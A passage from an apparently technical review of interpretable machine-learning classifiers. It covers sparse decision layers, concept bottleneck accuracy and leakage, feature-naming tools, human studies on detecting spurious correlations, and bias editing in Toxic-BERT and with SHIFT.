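In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) narrowed the gap with more accurate concept labels. They used an object detector to find each concept in the training images, discarded concepts it never found, and trained the concept layer on the resulting yes-or-no labels. With an average of five concepts per class, their model reached 75.79% on CUB-2011, about one point below the dense network in the table, and 73.15% on ImageNet, about three points below. On Places365 it reached about 42%, nearly seven points below.

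Some of this accuracy may come from concept leakage, because the detector searches each photograph only for concepts that a language model listed for the correct class. If a concept is listed for just one bird species, only photographs of that species can get a positive label, so the concept's unit can do well by recognising the species rather than the concept.

Papers on newer models report further gains. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* outperforms the sparse ordinary network on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet and roughly matches it on CUB-2011. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts to reproduce the predictions of a black-box network. It matches that network on most of six datasets, exceeds it on one and comes within two points on two others. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough for 90% of the model's full accuracy.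 Several of these datasets have 20 classes or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on ImageNet.

### The number of effective concepts

Accuracy figures for concept bottlenecks are comparable only if the models use similar numbers of concepts. With enough concepts, the names stop mattering. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for a concept layer with random weights. Suppose the network has $d$ deep features and the layer turns them into $k$ random weighted sums. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original features, a linear classifier on the random sums can imitate its score with an average squared error of at most

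$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{if } k<d, \qquad 0 \quad\text{if } k\ge d.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features along the direction where they vary most. The bound falls steadily as $k$ grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

The earlier waterbird example shows why. Its score, leaving out the constant, was $\text{bill}+3\times\text{water}$. If concept A is $\text{bill}+\text{water}$ and concept B is $\text{bill}-\text{water}$, then the same score can be written as $2A-B$. A developer could name A "long neck" and B "red crest", and the model would make the same predictions with the same bias towards water.

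Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\}.$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight between class $i$ and concept $j$. The label-free ImageNet model has an NEC of about 35. To reach a chosen NEC, they compute a regularisation path with glm-saga, take the layer whose NEC is closest to the target, and delete its smallest weights until its NEC matches the target exactly. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

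| Concept layer | CUB-2011, NEC 5 (%) | CUB-2011, average (%) | ImageNet, NEC 5 (%) | ImageNet, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.91 | 73.44 | 41.49 | 61.97 |
| Label-free | 53.51 | 69.11 | 60.30 | 67.92 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 | 75.82 | 73.15 | 73.98 |

The label-free model's ImageNet accuracy falls from 71.95% at its usual size to 60.30% with five concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a low NEC limits leakage, because random concepts then lose much of their accuracy. They do on ImageNet, but on CUB-2011 random concepts still reach 68.91%, 15 points above the label-free model. The feature extractor had already learned to separate the bird species, so even random mixtures of its features were informative. With CLIP's image encoder, random concepts reach only 25.37% on the same birds. A fair test therefore needs both a fixed NEC and a random concept layer on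 the same network for comparison.

They also repeated the leading-features test on CUB-2011, this time counting how many predictions changed when they kept only each class's five largest weights. This changed 49.21% of the label-free model's predictions, and 81.40% and 98.34% of the predictions from two other concept models. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, as expected from a model that already used an average of five concepts per class. Because NEC is an average, some classes can still use many more than five.

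The choice of NEC can change what a comparison seems to show. In *Concept Flow Models*, ImageNet models with 1,000 concepts and a 512-feature encoder all came within 0.25% of the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features themselves, whether their concepts were meaningful or random. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30, so its results cannot be compared directly with VLG-CBM's at an NEC of 5. The method in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reaches 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 10 concepts, which is more than twice its baseline but far too low to replace an ordinary classifier.

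### Accuracy with five features per class

The Hannover group's models show how much accuracy a developer can keep with about five features per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared them on the bird photographs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and ImageNet, using ResNet-50s throughout. The bird accuracies are higher than in the previous tables partly because Norrenbrock and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird.

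| Model | Features per class | CUB-2011 (%) | Stanford Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| glm-saga on a frozen network | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| PIP-Net | 11 or 12 | 82.0 | 86.5 | not tested |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

QPM loses between 0.3 and 1.9 points of accuracy compared with the dense network, while a five-feature layer on a frozen network loses between 5 and 18. Most of the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity therefore comes from keeping features that the network learned for a dense layer. In later work on MonoQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues report no significant gain from allowing more than five features per class on the real-world datasets they used.

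Another method that adapts the original network gets even closer on ImageNet. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy with 0.24% of the decision layer's weights in use, which would be about five weights per class in a network with 2,048 deep features.

A layer that is accurate with very few features can still explain little, because each feature may simply detect one class. PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that a frozen network with the newer set reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet using an average of 1.1 features per class. Many of its features already act as detectors for a single class. Someone inspecting such a layer would see that the model recognises a goldfish using a goldfish feature, but not whether that feature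 responds to the fish or the bowl.

Using few features can also cause a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. The MonoQPM paper tests for this with conformal prediction, where the model returns a set of possible labels large enough to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. Separating each feature's different meanings reduced the average size of these sets on ImageNet by a third, at a guaranteed rate of 88%. Features with several meanings had therefore made wrong classes look more plausible than they should.

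### The dispute over the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues against the myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The argument is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. On such data, a short list of rules or a small linear model is often as accurate as a complex model.

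Individual pixels have no such meaning, so an image model has to learn its features, and restricting how it combines them can exclude useful ones. In *FaCT* (2025), ImageNet accuracy rises with the number of concepts active in each image. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) finds a similar rise on smaller image datasets, but accuracy nearly levels off at 300 concepts.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) disputes that this trade-off is necessary, reporting that enforcing sparsity during CLIP's training makes its features interpretable without reducing performance. The paper acknowledges that the result needs confirmation on other architectures and kinds of data. Sparsity can also help when the training data are misleading. *CI-CBM* (2026) adds new classes to a model over time and represents the old classes with artificial concept scores. In this setting, a dense final layer did slightly worse than a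 sparse one, possibly because it relied too much on peculiarities of the artificial scores.

The evidence supports Rudin's view for structured data. It comes close to supporting it for narrow image tasks, such as identifying birds or cars, provided the features can adapt to the sparse layer. On ImageNet, the best of these classifiers are within about two points of the dense network. The gap is larger for scene recognition that uses features learned on another dataset. It is much larger for language models with sparse weights throughout, which need far more computation to match a dense model.

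### When the extra accuracy comes from a spurious cue

If the dense model gets some of its correct answers from a spurious cue, losing those answers may be an improvement, but all these comparisons treat a fall in average accuracy as a drawback. The table shows two invented classifiers for Waterbirds, with the average weighted by the training groups as before.

| Test group | Dense layer (%) | Sparse layer without water features (%) |
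|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99 | 96 |
| Landbirds on water | 80 | 95 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97 | 93 |
| Waterbirds on land | 55 | 92 |
| Weighted average | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The sparse layer lowers average accuracy by two points but raises accuracy on the worst group by 37. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the sparse layer had made the model worse.

Real models show a similar reversal. The SLDD-Model was 2.1 points less accurate than a dense ResNet-50 on ordinary bird photographs but 24.7 points more accurate on TravelingBirds. These figures come from separate papers that prepared their images differently, so only the direction of the change is reliable, and sparsity alone did not cause it.

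Srivastava and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds. The ordinary network was 0.9 points more accurate on CUB-2011, but both models scored 69.83% on Waterbirds. The ordinary network may therefore have done better on CUB-2011 by relying on backgrounds, though the difference is only about 50 photographs and could be due to chance. VLG-CBM was still about six points less accurate on Waterbirds than on CUB-2011, so the change of background reduced its accuracy too.

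The 5% rule can also select a layer that relies on the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, the background-only classifier's weighted average accuracy is just 2.3 points below that of Sagawa and colleagues' trained network. If the validation data have the same correlation as the training data, the sparsest layer within the tolerance could be one with a single water feature. That layer would make the bias easy to find but would be a bad classifier to deploy.

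### A procedure for choosing a level

A developer can reduce these risks by choosing the layer in the following way:

1. Set aside data that neither the feature extractor nor the decision layer has trained on. For any suspected cue, include examples that break its link with the label.
2. Fit a dense layer to the same features with the same solver, and use its accuracy as the baseline. This separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of refitting.
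3. Compute the regularisation path and plot average and worst-group accuracy against the number of features per class.
4. Decide how many features people have time to inspect, both per class and in total, and rule out any layer that exceeds either limit.
5. Choose the sparsest remaining layer with an acceptable loss. Judge the loss against the model's margin over guessing, and check whether a few classes account for most of it.
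6. Test the chosen layer with only its leading features. For a concept bottleneck, also test random concepts at the same NEC. If they do nearly as well, the accuracy is no evidence that the concept names are right.
7. If no readable layer is accurate enough, fine-tune the feature extractor to suit a sparse layer. The features will change, so anyone debugging the original model should also keep a sparse layer fitted to its frozen features.

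## Working out what each feature detects, and whether people can read it

A sparse decision layer for ImageNet reduces each class to a list of twenty or thirty features, but the list contains only index numbers and weights, not the fact that feature 1,204, say, responds to lakes. Wong and colleagues use two existing tools to work out what each feature detects. LIME finds the part of a real input that activates the feature, and feature visualisation synthesises an input that activates it strongly. Neither tool produces a name, so a person has to look at the result and decide what it shows.

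### Running LIME on a deep feature

LIME normally explains a model's final output for one input. Wong and colleagues apply it to a single deep feature instead. For an image network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the test images by how strongly they activate the feature, and take the highest. The lowest image shows what suppresses the feature.
2. Divide that image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour and texture.
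3. Make copies with different superpixels hidden, and record the feature's activation on each copy.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from the superpixels left visible. Those with the largest weights are the ones responsible.

Suppose the top image shows a duck on a lake under a clear sky, and the feature's activation is 2.0 (the numbers are invented). Hiding the duck lowers it to 1.8, hiding the sky to 1.9 and hiding the lake to 0.3. The regression gives the duck a weight of 0.2, the sky 0.1 and the lake 1.7, so the developer would conclude that the feature detects water.

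For text, they run LIME on every sentence in the validation set, not just on those that activate the feature most. Each word's score is its average weight:

$$\hat\beta_w=\frac{1}{K_w}\sum_{i,j\,:\,w_{ij}=w}\beta_{ij},$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is the LIME weight of the $j$-th word in sentence $i$, and $K_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs. The 30 highest-scoring words go into a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores.

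Averaging summarizes the whole dataset but loses the context of each use. If "sharp" has a weight of 0.6 in "a sharp comedy" and −0.6 in "a sharp decline in quality", its average is zero and it drops out of the cloud, although the feature responds to it in both sentences. The published procedure also sets no minimum number of occurrences, so a word that appears once can enter the cloud because of one noisy estimate.

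Word clouds for a sentiment classifier show that the sparse decision layer's three most important features for positive sentiment respond to positive words. But in the dense layer, the second most important feature for positive sentiment responds to negative words, which a reader would struggle to explain.

### Synthesising an input for the feature

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that increases the feature's activation. On an ordinary network, this usually produces fine, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. Wong and colleagues therefore use a software library, Lucid, that adds penalties to the objective:

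$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; f_j(x)-\rho\,P(x).$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $P(x)$ is large when the image contains abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lucid also favours images that still activate the feature after small shifts and rotations. The penalties make the picture easier to read but also affect its content, so a smooth shape may come partly from the penalty and partly from the feature.

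Wong and colleagues acknowledge that even with these penalties, the results for standard networks are often hard to interpret. This may be because such networks rely on patterns that people can't perceive. The visualisations in the main part of their paper therefore come from adversarially trained networks, which have learned to classify images correctly even after an attacker makes small changes to the pixels. The features of these networks tend to correspond better to things people recognise, and changing the pixels without any penalty is enough to produce a meaningful picture.

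The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives clearer feature visualisations than the standard one, but with a dense decision layer it is only 61.23% accurate on ImageNet, almost 13 points lower. It also has different features, so a developer who needs to debug a standard network can't use visualisations from a robust one instead, and may have to rely more on LIME.

### Predicting the model from five features

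To test whether sparsity helps people understand a model, Wong and colleagues ran a simulation study, in which people try to predict what the model will do. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed visualisations of five features that the model used for one ImageNet class, with their relative weights, but did not name the class. The annotator then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class.

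Each kind of decision layer had 1,000 tasks, covering 100 classes. Five annotators attempted each task, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote weighted by confidence. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Photograph with the highest score | Dense layer (%) | Sparse layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61 | 63.02 |
| Belongs to the hidden class | 44.02 | 72.22 |
| Belongs to another class | 30.64 | 57.33 |

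The last row is the most relevant to debugging. The averages imply that in about 60% of tasks the highest-scoring photograph did not belong to the hidden class. Annotators who saw the sparse layer's features still chose that photograph more often than not, so they were not just working out the class and looking for an example of it.

The test was fairly coarse, however. The right photograph came from the top 0.01% of images by the model's probability for the class, while the other two came from the 98th to 99th and 90th to 95th percentiles. The study also used an adversarially trained network, so the 63% may not carry over to a standard one.

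The gap between the two layers also doesn't prove that the sparse layer's features are easier to read one by one. The researchers drew the five features at random from those with more than 5% of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a substantial sample of its evidence. A dense layer has 2,048 features, and many more could pass the threshold, so five may have been too few to predict anything, however clear each picture was. A developer would benefit from the sparse layer's shorter list even if its features were no easier to read.

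People can also predict a model's output without noticing its faults. In the paper's "quill" example, the sparse layer's features for that class seem to include a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. An annotator could choose the right photograph because it contained a bottle, without asking whether a quill detector should depend on bottles. The background-only Waterbirds classifier would be the easiest of all to predict, even though it relies on a spurious correlation.

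### Noticing a cue that nobody has mentioned

To test directly whether people can spot a faulty model, researchers can give them one known to be faulty and ask whether they would use it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

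In a separate experiment, the researchers had confirmed that saliency maps can show when a network relies on a spurious background. They trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest, and it could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. All the explanation methods they tried gave weight to the background.

The participants made only limited use of this information. For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings with the three kinds of saliency map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants said the first model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. People cannot spot a spurious correlation this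 way if the test images contain the same correlation.

In a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to receive a warning about possible spurious cues or no warning. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. The explanations were saliency maps; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept; and a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

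| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, although explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the neutral point of the scale. The participants who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, which suggests general doubt more than detection of the fault. With a warning, only the TCAV group's rating fell below neutral, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspect concept first.

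In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained some medical-image models to rely on a hospital tag and confirmed that others ignored it. They checked this second group by adding the tag to images without one and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. Saliency maps often highlighted the tag even for the models that ignored it, so a developer who suspected the tag could find false support for the suspicion.

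*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the general conclusion, contending that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score all types of method on this ability. But even if an explanation contains enough information to identify a faulty model, readers may not use that information, as happened in the 54-person study.

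Neither user study tested a sparse decision layer, which has one clear advantage over a saliency map. The list of features for a class includes a hospital-tag detector whichever photograph the user is looking at, while a saliency map can highlight the tag only in a photograph that contains it. Researchers would have to repeat the 2022 design with sparse layers to learn whether people would notice the detector unprompted. Wong and colleagues' annotation study of ImageNet features doesn't answer this, because it asked people directly whether each pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings.

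### Readable weights and overlooked mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on a linear model that predicts New York apartment prices. The model has the same form as a sparse decision layer whose features are all correctly named. The experiments kept the predictions the same and changed only the presentation. In the main design, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not.

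In the first experiment, participants who saw a two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting the model's output, which agrees with the simulation study. But they followed its advice no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights were better at simulating the model, but they corrected this error less than those who could not. This difference in correction held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

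The researchers suspected that seeing the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination. The message improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of visible weights again essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people did worst when they saw all eight features and their weights, which supports keeping a layer small.

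These participants were members of the public judging individual predictions, while a developer studies the model itself. For developers, the paper offers some encouragement, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were looking for a weakness when they designed the misleading apartments, and they saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

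### Prototypes and confirmation bias

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. ProtoTree compares the image with a prototype at each branch of a decision tree. GradCAM draws a heat map for an ordinary network, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions. HIVE included 19 studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

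In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, with the class names hidden, and had to pick the right one. The table gives the results for bird photographs. Its last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right class chosen from four (%) |
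|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. They believed wrong predictions least often with ProtoPNet. But when participants chose among four classes, they did best with GradCAM, which explains an unmodified network, so an interpretable design did not guarantee a more useful explanation. When the GradCAM model was wrong, participants' accuracy on that task fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

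Kim and colleagues also compared the networks' similarity scores with people's own ratings of the same patches. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and they found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. These results support Hoffmann and colleagues' earlier objection that a network can score patches as similar when they don't look similar to people. Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk settings and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

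*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's design, arguing that people are unreliable when they grade vague qualities on a fine scale. It also argues that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. This is a reasonable objection to the similarity ratings. However, pilot studies found that ProtoTree's complete explanation, with up to ten decisions, overwhelmed participants.

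HIVE tested whether people could spot wrong predictions, not whether they could spot bias, which may be harder. For example, a background detector can lead a model to label a waterbird on a lake correctly, so the user sees a plausible explanation and a correct prediction.

In 2025, Enouen and Galhotra studied a task closer to debugging. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in PIP-Net and in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Each student did this for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, another image dataset. The students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, like the warned participants in the 2022 study. Six sessions are too few to estimate how often people miss such concepts.

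### Features with several meanings

All these studies assume that the explanation describes the feature accurately. The image version of LIME may not do so, because Wong and colleagues display only the most activating image for each feature. They report that further images gave similar results in their analysis. But in the QPM models described earlier, Norrenbrock and colleagues found nearly five clusters of activity per feature on ImageNet. If a feature responds to water, blue fabric and three other patterns, one image can show only one of them. A developer can look at more images, including some with moderate activation and some from each class that uses the feature.

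Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, list related problems with intervening on features inside a model. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also seem to control one behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the true cause. Much of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's activity into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They cite a feature associated with refusing requests that was found on chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A sparse decision layer avoids this translation step, but a developer who names its features from one dataset may still find that the names don't fit another.

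### Names written by other models

Naming thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use other models to do it. For instance, a language model wrote descriptions of neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' transformer, and these predicted the neurons' activity with 86.6% accuracy.

Even with that accuracy, a description can be far too broad. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of texts, and its description is wrong equally often about active and inactive ones. Out of 10,000 texts, about 87 of the 100 active ones would fit the description, but so would about 1,327 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 6% of the texts that fit the description would activate the neuron. Results are also worse under stricter tests. Most of the individual weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled had no rule that passed theirs.

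For images, the names in label-free concept bottlenecks are only as reliable as CLIP, which can itself confuse objects with their backgrounds.

### When the examples fit two names

A spurious correlation makes it hard for both people and models to name what a feature detects, because the object and the cue appear together in most examples. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the output masculine. The training text can't show whether that neuron detects doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, or men, in which case it is only expressing what the source text states.

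The Waterbirds dataset is less extreme, but its training images can mislead in the same way. Suppose a feature detects water perfectly, and a developer looks at ten random training images that activate it. Of the 1,241 training images with water, 1,057 show waterbirds, so the chance that all ten show a waterbird on water is about 20%. If the feature instead detects waterbirds, the chance is about 60%. Ten such images would fit either "water" or "waterbird", and someone who expects a bird classifier to look at birds will probably choose "waterbird".

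LIME can help by hiding the lake while leaving the bird visible, although an image with a missing region is unlike anything in the training data. The developer can also check the feature's activation on the few training images where the bird isn't on its usual background. Without group labels, the developer doesn't know which images those are and has to create such images by editing others.

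## Finding and confirming biases in a text classifier

Text is easier to edit than photographs, because a developer can replace one word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Wong and colleagues read word clouds to look for a known social bias in a toxicity classifier. They then used the word clouds of a film-review classifier to choose replacement words that should change its predictions.

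### Identity words in Toxic-BERT

Toxic-BERT is a public BERT model that labels Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier research had found that it treats the mention of an identity group as evidence of toxicity, so it might flag a harmless comment for naming a religion. Wong and colleagues audited it in three steps:

1. They froze the model and fitted a sparse decision layer to its deep features.
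2. For each feature that detects toxicity, they drew a LIME word cloud of the 30 words that raise it most.
3. They counted the words that refer to nationalities, religions or sexual identities and are not toxic in themselves.

These identity words made up 27% of the words in the clouds. LIME measures a word's effect on the feature, so a high LIME score is better evidence that the feature depends on the word than the word's frequency in toxic comments is.

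The bias was much harder to see in the original dense layer, where only 7.5% of the words for the ten most heavily weighted features referred to identity groups. The leading-features test described earlier helps explain why, because the dense layer's top five features did little better than guessing on toxic comments. The word clouds for the leading features therefore show little of what the model relies on, and identity words can influence its predictions through features much further down the list.

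The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The paper gives no rule for counting identity words, and 7.5% of the 300 words in ten 30-word clouds would be 22.5, which is not a whole number, so either the figure is approximate or the count left some words out. The paper also omits the percentage for clouds of randomly chosen features, which would show how many identity words to expect by chance.

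According to Wong and colleagues, Borkan and colleagues had to collect identity labels for the comments in 2019 to measure the bias in the standard model. With such labels, a researcher can compare the model's errors on comments about different groups. The word clouds need no labels, but somebody has to notice the identity words and recognise them as a problem. Wong and colleagues already knew about the bias, so their audit doesn't show how often a developer without that knowledge would find it.

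The sparse layer is also fitted separately, so it could rely on identity words more than the original does. For Toxic-BERT, the earlier research had already shown that the original was biased. For a model without such research, the developer would have to check by editing some comments and running them through both versions.

### Replacing a word to change the prediction

Wong and colleagues developed an automatic way to make such edits and tried it on a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each deep feature has two word clouds, one for words that raise it and one for words that lower it. The procedure is as follows:

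1. Take a sentence and the label that the model predicts for it.
2. List every word in the sentence that supports this label through some feature. A word qualifies if it raises a feature with a positive weight for the label, or lowers a feature with a negative weight.
3. Choose one of these pairs of word and feature at random.
4. Replace the word with a random word from the same feature's opposite cloud, and run the model again.

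For example, one feature rises with "likable" and falls with "irritating". Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the model's score from 0.73 to 0.34. Scores below 0.5 count as negative, so the predicted label changed.

Replacements of this kind changed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. These figures cover only sentences for which a replacement was available for both layers, but the results were similar without this restriction. Part of the gap probably arises because the word clouds for the dense layer's leading features mix positive and negative words, so a replacement from the opposite cloud may not reverse the sentiment.

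A changed label doesn't prove that the chosen feature caused the change, because a new word can alter every deep feature at once. A comparison with random negative words would show how much the choice of feature matters.

The film-review experiment does not reveal a bias either, because something irritating really is worse than something likable, and a sound classifier should change its answer too. To test for bias, the developer needs a replacement that leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, a toxicity classifier might score "My neighbour is Muslim" at 0.62 and "My neighbour is left-handed" at 0.08 (invented numbers). Both sentences are harmless, so the difference suggests a bias. If it persists across many sentences and several neutral replacements, the identity word is the likely cause.

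### SHIFT: editing the features inside a dense model

The main alternative to a sparse decision layer leaves the dense network's weights unchanged and translates its internal activity into more readable features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove a gender bias from a profession classifier, with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

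They started with Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention layers, its MLP layers and its residual stream. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues keep this error term in the calculation, so the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original until someone changes a feature.

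Marks and colleagues took their training data from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then averaged Pythia's internal activations over each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages. The labels were equally consistent with classifying by profession or by gender.

SHIFT then has four steps:

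1. Find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, refit the linear classifier on the same training data.

For the first step, the effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero:

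$$\text{effect}=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x),\qquad m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x).$$

Here $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If removing a feature lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. The features with the largest effects and the connections between them form a sparse feature circuit.

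The circuit for the profession classifier had 67 features. For each one, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most without it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

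They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "match with gender" column shows how often the classifier's answers would be correct if read as guesses about gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Match with gender (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
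| Scores for 20 chosen keywords only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that separate gender from profession. Refitting helped even though gender still predicted every training label, presumably because the edited activations contained little information about gender.

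Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on ordinary neurons because they could not interpret the neurons. Raters gave the most influential neurons in this task an average interpretability score of 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most influential autoencoder features. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may find such features easier to interpret than most people would.

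According to Marks and colleagues, SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment supports this only weakly because they planted the gender cue themselves and also judged the features. SHIFT also needs autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of computing to train, and it cannot interpret the error term, the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. In their autoencoders, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a cue in that part would have no readable feature to remove.

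### Later tests of sparse autoencoders on spurious cues

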